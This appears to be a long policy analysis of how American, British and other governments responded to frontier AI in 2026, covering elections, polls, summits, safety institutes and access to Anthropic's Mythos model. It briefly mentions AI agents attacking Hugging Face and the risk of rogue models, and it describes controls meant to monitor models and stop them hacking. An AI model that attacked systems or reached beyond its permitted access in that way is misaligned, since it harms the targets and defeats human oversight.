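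Studies disagree about whether comments change rules. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Yackee and others which found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study by Love of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the agency had not changed the binding text. Agencies often cited well-funded groups' arguments in order to reject them, apparently to protect the rule in court. Officials may therefore give a company's comment close attention without changing the rule.

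The strongest remaining argument for capture is that Congress has passed no law on frontier AI despite three years of alarm, but this is weak evidence because Congress passes few technology laws of any kind. Delay suits companies that prefer voluntary arrangements such as the accord of September 2026, and lobbyists may well have contributed to it. But Congress has also failed to pass the override of state laws that much of the industry wanted.

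## Leaders, elections and public opinion

Companies, scientists and rival states can press a government to pay attention to AI, but the people in office decide how to respond, and elections can change who holds office. A new leader can reverse an AI policy in a day. But several leaders have changed their approach to AI while in office, so circumstances seem to matter about as much as who governs.

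### Biden and Trump

President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The risks from AI were the same as the day before and only the president had changed, so the revocation is the clearest evidence that AI policy depends on who governs. Had she won the election, Kamala Harris, Biden's vice-president, would almost certainly have kept the order.

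It is harder to tell whether Trump or his party made the difference. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, but Trump's campaign largely controlled that platform. In Congress, party only weakly predicts views on AI. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used votes and public statements to rate every member from sceptic to booster on five AI subjects. The average Republican and the average Democrat were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and differed clearly only on data centres.

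Trump's personal worries seem to have had little effect on his early policy. After OpenAI executives showed him a video generator in June 2024, he asked what would happen if foreign adversaries used AI to impersonate him, according to The Straits Times. The executives told him that techniques such as watermarking could reduce the risk. Trump still revoked Biden's order, which had required officials to develop guidance on watermarking.

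Circumstances had more effect. Trump signed his own order on testing frontier models in June 2026. Neither the president nor the party in power had changed since the revocation, so the alarm over Mythos is the most likely reason. In September he also brokered voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, much as Biden had in July and September 2023 (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The two presidents differed most over whether to compel companies, since Biden's order had also required developers of advanced models to report to the government.

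### Three British prime ministers

In Britain, party affiliation is a poor predictor of attention to frontier AI. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, gave the subject far more time in 2023 than Keir Starmer's government did in 2025, despite Labour's promise of binding rules. Sunak's personal interest probably explains part of this. He also took up the subject just after ChatGPT's release and researchers' warnings, whereas Starmer took office in a quieter period with a promise to revive the economy.

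Starmer's government paid more attention to the risks of AI after the Mythos announcement. In December 2025 Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, told MPs that the technology secretary had promised to legislate where there was a need but had not committed to an AI bill (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Four months later, after the announcement, ministers in the same government were warning businesses about AI cyberattacks.

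Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. His first plans for AI were mostly about growth, and he didn't warn of a tipping point until late November. If he had taken office with a strong interest in severe risks, he would probably have started with them, so the autumn's incidents and warnings explain his concern better than the change of leader does.

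None of the three had passed a law on frontier models by early December 2026. They differed considerably in how much attention they gave to severe risks, but much less in how far they were willing to regulate them.

### Two camps in the Trump administration

Disagreements inside one government can matter as much as a change of government. After Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wanted stronger protections. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the former AI adviser David Sacks thought regulation would hold the industry back. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) places the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with Bessent, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, with Sacks.

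Officials' jobs explain some of this. A Treasury secretary has to answer for a banking crisis, and a cyber director for a successful attack. Vice-President JD Vance is harder to classify. He dismissed talk of AI safety in Paris in 2025, but by spring 2026, according to The Straits Times, he was among officials suggesting that the government use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make AI companies disclose information and work with security agencies. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had threatened Anthropic with the same law for nearly the opposite reason, because the company wanted extra safeguards on military uses of its models.

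The outcome of these disputes depended partly on which officials had powers they could use. In June, Bessent tried to persuade Anthropic to take down its newest models voluntarily. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had played a smaller part in the testing order, but he controlled export licences and used them. Afterwards, both Anthropic and OpenAI behaved as if Trump's voluntary testing scheme were compulsory.

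Bessent's planned independent regulator would have resembled the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers under government supervision. AI companies would have helped set its safety standards. By mid-September the plan had not got past the drafting stage.

The conflict between Sacks and Bessent probably increased senior officials' attention to AI but slowed their action on it. Neither could overrule the other, so their disagreements went up to Wiles and Trump. This took up the time of the two people whose attention is scarcest, and it gave anyone who could reach the president late in the process a chance to stop a decision.

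### September and October 2026

Trump had dismissed the September warnings, but on 19 September he said he intended to create a government force for AI, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

On 29 September he and the heads of six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking or getting into systems they should not reach.
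2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the process and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The accord is voluntary, and its text suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, told Curi that outside audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law. Shareholders could presumably sue directors who ignored an auditor's warning. But securities law is meant to protect investors rather than the public, and it has less force over companies that have not yet gone public, such as OpenAI. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to claims of illegal collusion.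 Plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination between companies to slow AI development.

The same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The order exempted documents already issued and gave officials 60 days to draft a legal definition. The White House wanted a name that conveyed the technology's promise. The public seems unconvinced. In one poll, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred the new term. The change could also confuse debate about severe risks, because under the government's new terminology, a call to ban superintelligence becomes a call to ban all AI.

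Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It has four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and the new White House lead on AI
- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael
- Scott Kupor

The Force will consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report is therefore due at the start of February 2027, after the midterm elections and after a new Congress has taken office.

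A president can use a task force to look busy while putting off a decision, and the deadline fits this suspicion. None of the four leaders was among the officials who had pushed hardest for oversight. But Ferguson's agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic that same month, so not all the leaders are friendly to the industry. Kupor denied that the administration was neglecting the subject and argued that fixed rules would soon be obsolete. His argument is stronger against detailed technical standards than against a duty to report accidents, which would not need rewriting with each new model.

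In less than four weeks, Trump went from having no concerns about extinction to setting up a body to study AI's risks. He was paying more attention to the subject, but he still opposed mandatory rules, and Kupor described his instructions as "we need to win".

### Whether Congress follows the public

Politicians might pay attention to AI because the public does. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested this with American data from January 2017 to December 2019:

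1. Schiff collected about 4.9 million public Twitter posts that used the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned it.
2. Lists of keywords identified which of these presented AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or competition with other countries. A post could count under more than one heading.
3. Schiff added up the posts and articles for each week and allowed for each group's own trend, because two rising totals can look related even if neither affects the other.
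4. One statistical model then checked whether Congress posted more than usual in the weeks when the public did. A second model included the public, Congress and the newspaper together, and checked whether a rise in one group's attention came before a rise in another's.

When public posts about AI rose by one standard deviation, a typical weekly swing, members of Congress posted about 22% more on AI that week. The effect of congressional posts on public posts was only about 2%, which suggests that the public was leading Congress. Congressional posts about innovation rose 20%. Posts about ethics rose 13% and posts about competition rose 4%, but neither increase was statistically distinguishable from chance. The second model showed the same pattern.

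The share of Congress's posts on AI that discussed ethics nevertheless rose from almost zero to about half in those three years, perhaps because members were listening to academics, campaign groups or one another.

The effect is small in absolute terms, since 22% amounted to about one and a half extra posts a week from all of Congress. People who use the hashtag #AI are not typical of the public and are probably keener on the technology. An event such as a product launch could have prompted both groups to post in the same week, so Schiff warns against treating the results as proof of cause. The lack of a clear result for ethics is weak evidence that the public had no influence there, because Congress posted so little that only a large effect would have stood out.

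The study's largest limitation is that its data end almost three years before ChatGPT's release, at a time when few voters had a view on frontier AI. Schiff also did not measure safety as a separate frame. The study therefore cannot show whether Congress would ignore the much wider public fear of AI in 2026.

### Concern and salience

Polls on AI often measure concern, meaning how worried people are when asked about it. Politicians have more reason to care about salience, which is how important people think AI is compared with other issues. Americans and Britons were very concerned about AI in 2026, but its salience was much lower.

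**United States.** Public First, a research firm, polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September, just after Amodei's essay. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, 48% wanted to pause its development, and 31% wanted it to continue.

Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (October 2026) found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, reported in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, about four in ten voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress, while about eight in ten said the same of living costs.

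Party seems to affect how important voters consider AI more than how much they fear it. In the Politico poll, 61% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, not far below the 72% of voters on the left. But in Pew's survey, AI was very important to 54% of voters who backed Democratic candidates and only 34% of those who backed Republicans. According to Irtafax, nearly half of Trump's voters also thought the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

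**United Kingdom.** The Politico poll also covered Britain and four other countries, and 45% to 51% of people in each of the six countries wanted a pause. In another September poll, by Opinium, 69% of British adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Almost a quarter said they had cut down on AI or stopped using it because of the warnings.

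AI still does not rank high among Britons' concerns. For its *Issues Index* (2026), Ipsos asked 1,003 adults in July 2026 to name the most important issues facing the country. Immigration led with 43%, and AI was not among the top eleven answers, the lowest of which got 11%. In the November edition, reported in Fakti's *Inflation equals immigration as the leading concern in the UK*, inflation and immigration tied at 37%, followed by the economy.

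Such rankings may understate AI's political importance, because people who worry about AI can tell pollsters that they worry about jobs. The share of British adults who called employment an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026, according to the national statistics office, ONS (2026). The economy was also slowing, so AI explains only part of the rise. But Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that one in three adults thought AI could put their own job at risk. A government responding to this worry will probably look at training and redundancy before frontier safety.

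### Campaigns for a ban on superintelligence

Organised groups can bring an issue directly to legislators even when few voters put it first. In autumn 2026 more than 70 British MPs and peers urged Burnham to support a law against developing superintelligence and to seek an international agreement preventing it, according to The Jakarta Post. The previous December, a Control AI campaign for stricter rules had gathered over 100 names. The lower number in 2026 does not necessarily mean that interest had fallen, because a ban is a much larger request than stricter rules. In his statement of 30 November, Burnham asked for AI to stay under human control, which was much less than the MPs and peers wanted.

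A Commons debate on 10 December 2025 shows what such campaigns can achieve and where they lose control of what is discussed. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened it by thanking two members of the campaign group PauseAI for helping him prepare, and people from Control AI watched from the public gallery. Mohamed defined the subject as AI that could directly harm or kill people, quoted the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and asked for an AI bill.

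Other members soon raised mental health chatbots, sign language translation, and bias against women in image generators and on LinkedIn. The campaigners had obtained parliamentary time to discuss severe risks, but MPs used much of it to discuss harms their constituents already knew about. Such debates also end without a vote on the subject, so they don't require the minister to change anything.

In the United States, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would pause AI development, ban superintelligence, and direct the government to work with other countries to prevent it worldwide. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, co-sponsored the bill, and they announced it before releasing its full text. With Trump in the White House, it has almost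 no chance of becoming law soon. Kingdon's theory would suggest that it may still matter as a ready proposal if a worse incident changes the politics.

### Data centres and the midterms

Local opposition to data centres has influenced American politicians more than the fear of superintelligence has. In March 2026 an analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* expected AI to be "background music" that amplified worries about the economy. He was right that the economy would come first, but data centres became a prominent issue of their own.

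Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres had helped shape key races. Democrats who took hard lines on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. FOX 2 Detroit reported in *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) that voters approved 44 local ballot measures restricting data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. Only one community, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, voted in favour of data centres.

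*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, cites an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The combined 56% is higher than the 44% for AI in Pew's survey. The questions differed, but a data centre is also easier to picture than a dangerous model, and it has a site, an owner and a possible effect on the electricity bill. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were not the most crucial issue for voters, and that most Republicans who opposed having one nearby still voted Republican.

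Some claims about the election results go further than the evidence. Newsweek concluded that the lawmakers keenest on AI were the most likely to lose, because 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had "booster" scores. But Republicans generally scored higher on data centres and had a bad year, so the figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had supported a national moratorium on data centres, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*. They did not say how many losing candidates had also supported one, so the count cannot show that the position won votes.

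Better evidence that voters changed politicians' behaviour comes from before the election. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but announced in 2026 that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, also changed his position. Both lost, but they had evidently decided that their earlier positions were politically risky, even though Trump was telling communities that they would end up "backwards and poor" if they rejected data centres.

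Voters' pressure over data centres is only loosely connected to frontier AI safety. Voters who oppose a data centre often also think AI does more harm than good, and one conservative strategist told Nazzaro and Frazin that the buildings symbolise a fear of being replaced. But the rules voters asked for concern land, water and electricity. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott, has promised a moratorium in a state with more than 400 data centres. A moratorium might leave companies with less computing power for training new models, or lead them to build elsewhere, but it would not require them to test those models for dangerous abilities.

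## How attention spreads between countries and why it differs

Leaders also learn what to worry about from other leaders. Andy Burnham's allies told Politico that several people had impressed on him how powerful AI is after he became prime minister, including Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, British intelligence officials and King Charles. Enikos.gr, which relayed the story, reported that his aides did not think any single event had changed his mind. Another source said the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had convinced him the matter was serious. According to the same source, Burnham then asked AISI to write down its strongest concerns before he appeared in front of MPs. If so, AISI wrote its letter largely because Burnham was already paying attention.

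Private conversations like these leave few records. Attention also spreads more visibly, through summits, institutions that governments copy from one another, scientific reports that many governments sponsor, and the fear of being left out.

### Four summits, from safety to impact

Governments held four large AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. Over that period, the hosts' aims and the summits' names moved steadily away from safety.

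| Summit | Host's main aim | Who signed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | A declaration and a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | A network of safety institutes and voluntary commitments by companies |
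| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Trusted AI, shared benefits and independent access to AI | 58 countries, but not the United States or Britain | A declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Growth and social good | 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two organisations | A declaration, voluntary initiatives and investment pledges to India |

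Six weeks before the Bletchley summit, the British government set out five objectives for it in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), four of them about frontier safety. It largely got the text it wanted. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the participants accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They also recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, so economic growth was a concern from the start.

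Leaders and ministers signed separate texts in Seoul, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records. France, which hosted the next summit, listed sovereignty and the sharing of benefits among its aims in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. In his speech at the summit, JD Vance attacked excessive regulation and promised that AI would make people "more productive, more prosperous, and more free", according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Macron responded soon afterwards that AI needed rules to move forward.

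The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) lists 58 countries as signatories to the Paris declaration, while other reports give 60 or 61. The difference probably arises because the official list, the Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration*, places international bodies straight after the countries, followed by universities, campaign groups and the company Hugging Face.

About three times as many countries signed the New Delhi declaration as signed the Bletchley one, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. The signatories presented security mainly as a way to build trust and increase AI's benefits, much as American officials had in the strategy papers of 2016 to 2020. India's technology minister called the summit a "grand success" and said it had brought the country more than $250 billion in infrastructure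 investment pledges, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026).

The US government signed the summit declaration in New Delhi a year after refusing to sign the one in Paris, but this does not mean it had become more interested in cooperating on safety. A host who wants nearly every country to sign has to remove anything that one of them might refuse, and a text without commitments is easy to sign.

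### Copied institutes and shared reports

Other countries have found Britain's AI Safety Institute easier to copy than any law. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) describes a first wave of operating institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel. A second wave includes France, Canada, South Korea, Germany, Brazil and India. Ministers can set up an institute without new powers from parliament, which helps explain why India has one even though it passed only one AI law between 2016 and 2025.

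Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that governments at Seoul agreed to link these institutes in a network. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and says it works on the measurement, evaluation and science of advanced AI. A government that copies another country's institute still needs access to models to test, and the US export directive of June 2026 cut off that access for foreign safety institutes along with everyone else.

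Shared reports spread evidence to governments with few experts of their own. The United Nations (UN) created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, with 40 members from all parts of the world, and it published its first findings in July 2026. The panel warned that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may act too late. Its chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. AISI's trends report also recommends no policies.

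Officials and experts at a meeting that month thought that international forums were starting to agree on AI's risks, and gave some of the credit to the UN report and the International AI Safety Report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion without naming the speakers. Bengio led one of the two reports and co-chaired the panel behind the other, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between independent reports would. He had also advised Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, and he attended Macron's meeting on AI safety in November 2026. He is an example of a policy entrepreneur who works across countries, and because of his prominence, several governments may be hearing much the same judgement through different institutions.

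Despite the reports, governments' priorities still differ from those of other groups. Before all 193 UN members met in Geneva in July to discuss AI, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) first. Most other groups put safety first.

### Three proposals in the autumn of 2026

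The alarm of 2026 brought safety back to international meetings. On 9 November Macron gathered about 50 participants, in person and by video, including the leaders of Canada, Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, the US Treasury secretary, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes its main commitments:

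1. Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating models, covering cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control.
2. They will publish results that are not sensitive in a shared public repository.
3. Developers will disclose known risks, admit qualified outside evaluators and keep a way to shut their models down.
4. Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

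These promises are much more specific than anything in the New Delhi declaration, but the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Far fewer countries signed than in New Delhi. The Next Web counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken part in the meeting.

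Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told a summit on AI safety in Barbados that countries should agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. In September he had responded to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown by warning against "a race to the bottom on AI safety". Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reported that he favoured a serious international summit but thought there was no time to prepare one for that month's General Assembly. His term ends at the close of 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep the deadline.

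Burnham's proposal has a fixed date and a host with a reason to pursue it. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and he wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit that November. 10 Downing Street lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
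3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which would help governments that cannot test a frontier model themselves. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had made a similar proposal at the G20 in November 2025, calling for a worldwide AI compact with effective human oversight and a ban on using AI for deepfakes, crime or terrorism (Mohan, 2025, *India's message clear, trade should be trusted*). The United States boycotted that summit. Modi's proposal drew far less attention than Burnham's did a year later, after Mythos and the Hugging Face attack.

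The compact's largest obstacle may be the "Carolina Principles", a set of non-binding American guidelines that all G20 members, including Britain and the EU, endorsed on 2 September 2026. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that the principles favour separate rules for each sector and discourage new regulators for AI. Twenty days later Burnham told the UN that he would seek "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. The two positions are compatible if the standards are technical and existing bodies apply them, but they would conflict if Burnham wanted a new authority to enforce them.

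Some British officials hope for a similar division, agreeing first on standards that companies can largely supervise themselves and leaving any formal global agreement for later, since the United States, China or both would probably resist it. The schedule is also awkward. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, but the G20's negotiators usually settle the outline of a summit agreement in meetings between December and March. According to another of Politico's sources, he worked out the four principles hurriedly over the weekend before he announced them. A Labour MP complained that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted.

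### Do summits cause attention or record it?

Summit hosts have usually taken an interest in AI before they issue invitations. Rishi Sunak had discussed existential threats with company heads before he announced the Bletchley summit, and Burnham was already worried when he proposed the compact. Themes also vary with the host. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) reports on an analysis of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024. Germany's presidency stressed AI in finance, Argentina's stressed education, Indonesia's promoted chatbots for tourists, and Brazil's raised bias in hiring. These themes seem to reflect each government's existing interests more than they create new ones.

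Summit documents can also be a poor record of what governments are thinking about. Turobov found that the G20 never used the language of competition, race or rivalry when discussing AI governance, and concluded that members had kept their other disputes out of those discussions. Another explanation is that diplomats omit from a consensus text anything that would stop a member from signing it. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in 2022, so at least two members were thinking about rivalry while they signed documents that did not mention it.

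The best evidence that summits affect what governments do comes from their deadlines. Officials can postpone a difficult subject for years, but they need a position before their minister speaks at a summit. The British government later told Parliament that, before Bletchley, it had pressed frontier companies to publish their safety policies and prepared to launch its own institute. Governments at Seoul likewise expected the next edition of Bengio's report in time for the Paris summit.

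Countries invited to a summit probably learn more from it than the host does. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda attended the Bletchley summit, and the invitation to discuss catastrophic risk from frontier models may have led somebody in each government to study the subject. All eleven countries that ThePrint names as having or launching institutes also attended. But Britain had invited the leading AI nations, which were the most likely to found institutes anyway, and 17 other countries that signed the summit's declaration are not on ThePrint's list.

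Any attention summits create seems to fade unless something else sustains it. Governments turned towards growth within about 15 months of the Bletchley summit. In February 2026, 86 countries endorsed secure and trustworthy AI in New Delhi, but seven weeks later Mythos surprised most finance ministers. The institutes and reports that came out of summits have lasted better than leaders' interest.

### How strategies reach lower-income countries

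Lower-income countries have recently adopted AI strategies faster than rich ones, many of which already had them. Stanford HAI attributes the spread partly to international cooperation, technical assistance and governments copying one another's policies. The same thing happened earlier with rules that keep data inside a country or restrict its transfer abroad. These rules multiplied from about 2016, when the EU adopted its data protection law and other governments began to follow it. By 2024, sub-Saharan Africa had 71 such measures, compared with 3 in North America.

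Governments that copy another country's AI strategy also copy its priorities, and most national strategies are about using AI. A copied strategy is also weak evidence that ministers have thought closely about the subject. AI turned out to have written parts of South Africa's draft AI policy, which Business Day called a humiliation for the government.

The United States and China have also given these governments reasons to see AI as a means of development. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth, and 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish the cooperation organisation that China had proposed. A government that hopes for chips, training or investment from either country has little to gain by raising concerns about loss of control over AI.

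The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies. It argues that most of the world is building AI governance around domestic solutions to shared problems, and that Western governments have failed to notice. This domestic focus is not a failure to understand the risks. An African health ministry that wants AI to work in local languages, for example, is dealing with a real problem, but it will have little to contribute when a frontier model threatens the country's banks.

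### Why the same signal draws different responses

The EU, Japan, South Korea, India and South Africa all heard about Mythos, the Hugging Face attack and the September warnings. Four factors might explain why they responded differently: whether they have their own frontier AI companies, how many technical experts their governments can call on, what the law allows them to do, and how much they depend on foreign models.

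| | Home-grown frontier companies | Technical staff | Legal powers | Dependence on foreign models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Mistral, behind the leading American companies | The Commission's AI Office; institutes in France and Germany | The AI Act, with fines and powers to demand information | High |
| Japan | None at the frontier | An institute from the first wave | A 2025 law that mainly promotes AI | High |
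| South Korea | None at the frontier, but major chipmakers | An institute from the second wave | A framework law combining support for industry with safeguards | High |
| India | None at the frontier | A new institute; many researchers, but a net loss of talent | One AI law from 2016 to 2025 | High, with large American investments |
| South Africa | None | No known institute for testing frontier models | No AI law by the end of 2025; a national policy still in draft | High |

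The outer columns explain little about the differences among these five, because all of them depend on foreign models and only the EU has a company near the frontier. The columns explain more about how the five differ from the United States. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* points out that a country that hosts most of the leading developers gains less from international oversight than one that hosts none. Many countries without developers would benefit from international standards but have little power to insist on them.

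Legal powers and staff vary much more. The European Commission could send OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information and prepare investigations because a law authorized it to. Its officials have also spoken most directly about severe risks. At the G20 meeting that endorsed the Carolina Principles, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said governments should work together to prepare for attacks by rogue AI models.

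**Japan.** The 2025 law set up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national plan, which gives AI an official place at the top of government. But the law's purpose is to promote research and use. At Macron's November meeting, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi offered the expertise of Japan's institute and wanted countries to share more about assessing risks. She also said that countries could oversee models in different ways. A government with good testers and few powers of compulsion would probably prefer technical cooperation.

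South Korea passed 17 AI-related laws from 2016 to 2025, the most of the five apart from the EU. Because it legislates on AI so often, it would probably have passed its framework law even if it had not hosted the 2024 summit shortly before. South Korea also earns a great deal from selling chips for AI, which gives its ministers a strong reason to sustain the AI boom.

India has the second-largest number of AI researchers and inventors outside China, at about 50,000, and loses more of them abroad than it attracts. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to invest a combined $52.5 billion there. The government has therefore mostly treated AI as a question of investment and fair access. But the share of Indians concerned about AI rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise among 30 countries in an Ipsos survey, while the share excited about it rose by 2 points.

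A warning about AI can reach a country where nobody is able to act on it, as happened in South Africa. Within about a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, Business Day argued that his warning might sound alarmist but should spur governments into urgent action. It recommended starting with national policies because a worldwide agreement would take much longer. But the South African government had no testing institute to assess Coxon's claims and no AI law to enforce. When South Africa chaired the G20 in 2025, leaders approached AI mainly as a way to achieve inclusive development, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

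Five cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors, and the laws and institutes themselves resulted from earlier attention. The EU began writing the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, so its powers in 2026 partly reflect what worried its officials in 2021. The comparison still suggests that a state's existing tools shape its response to a new signal. States with a law question companies, those with testers offer to test, and those with neither are more likely to ask for access and investment.

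### Unequal access to Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview gave governments an unusually direct reason to compare their positions, because those with access could start repairing their software before those without it. Access depended first on Anthropic and then on the US government.

American companies and agencies got access to the model first, in April. Britain's AISI could also test it that month, though being able to test a model doesn't mean being able to use it to protect hospitals and banks.

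The EU had to spend weeks negotiating for access, which Anthropic offered in early June, according to Chatham House. The US export directive took that access away on 12 June. The first organisations to regain access were all American. After the US government lifted the directive at the end of June, Anthropic said it was working with officials to extend access to international partners. Most other governments never had access, although nobody seems to have published a count.

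In April, officials outside the United States had mostly asked how dangerous the model was and whether their banks were safe. These were safety questions that a good testing institute could help answer. In June, the same officials found that the US commerce secretary could remove their access overnight with a letter, which testing could not prevent. Governments now had to ask whose permission they needed to defend themselves. Their options were to build their own models, get onto a list of trusted partners, or seek international guarantees.

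The G7 leaders met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June, days after the directive. Their formal declarations said little about frontier safety, but they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced models. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that the heads of both companies made that call and that Canada supported them. Such a scheme would help its members but widen the gap between them and everyone else. Three weeks later in Geneva, Guterres called for guaranteed access for developing countries.

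Governments feared dependence before Mythos and pursued sovereign AI partly for that reason, but their worry was general until the June directive caused a specific loss. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe described a "major panic" among people outside the United States who think about AI policy. In July the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether, or on what terms, Britain would have access to the most powerful systems.

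Dependence on foreign models probably makes a government pay more attention to AI, but shifts some of that attention from what a model might do to who controls it. It can also make ministers more careful about offending the supplier. Burnham announced a new AI defence partnership with the United States on 22 September (The Business Times, *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*), soon after the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from AISI. Moving closer to Washington is a reasonable response for a country that cannot replace American models, though Burnham may have wanted the partnership anyway.

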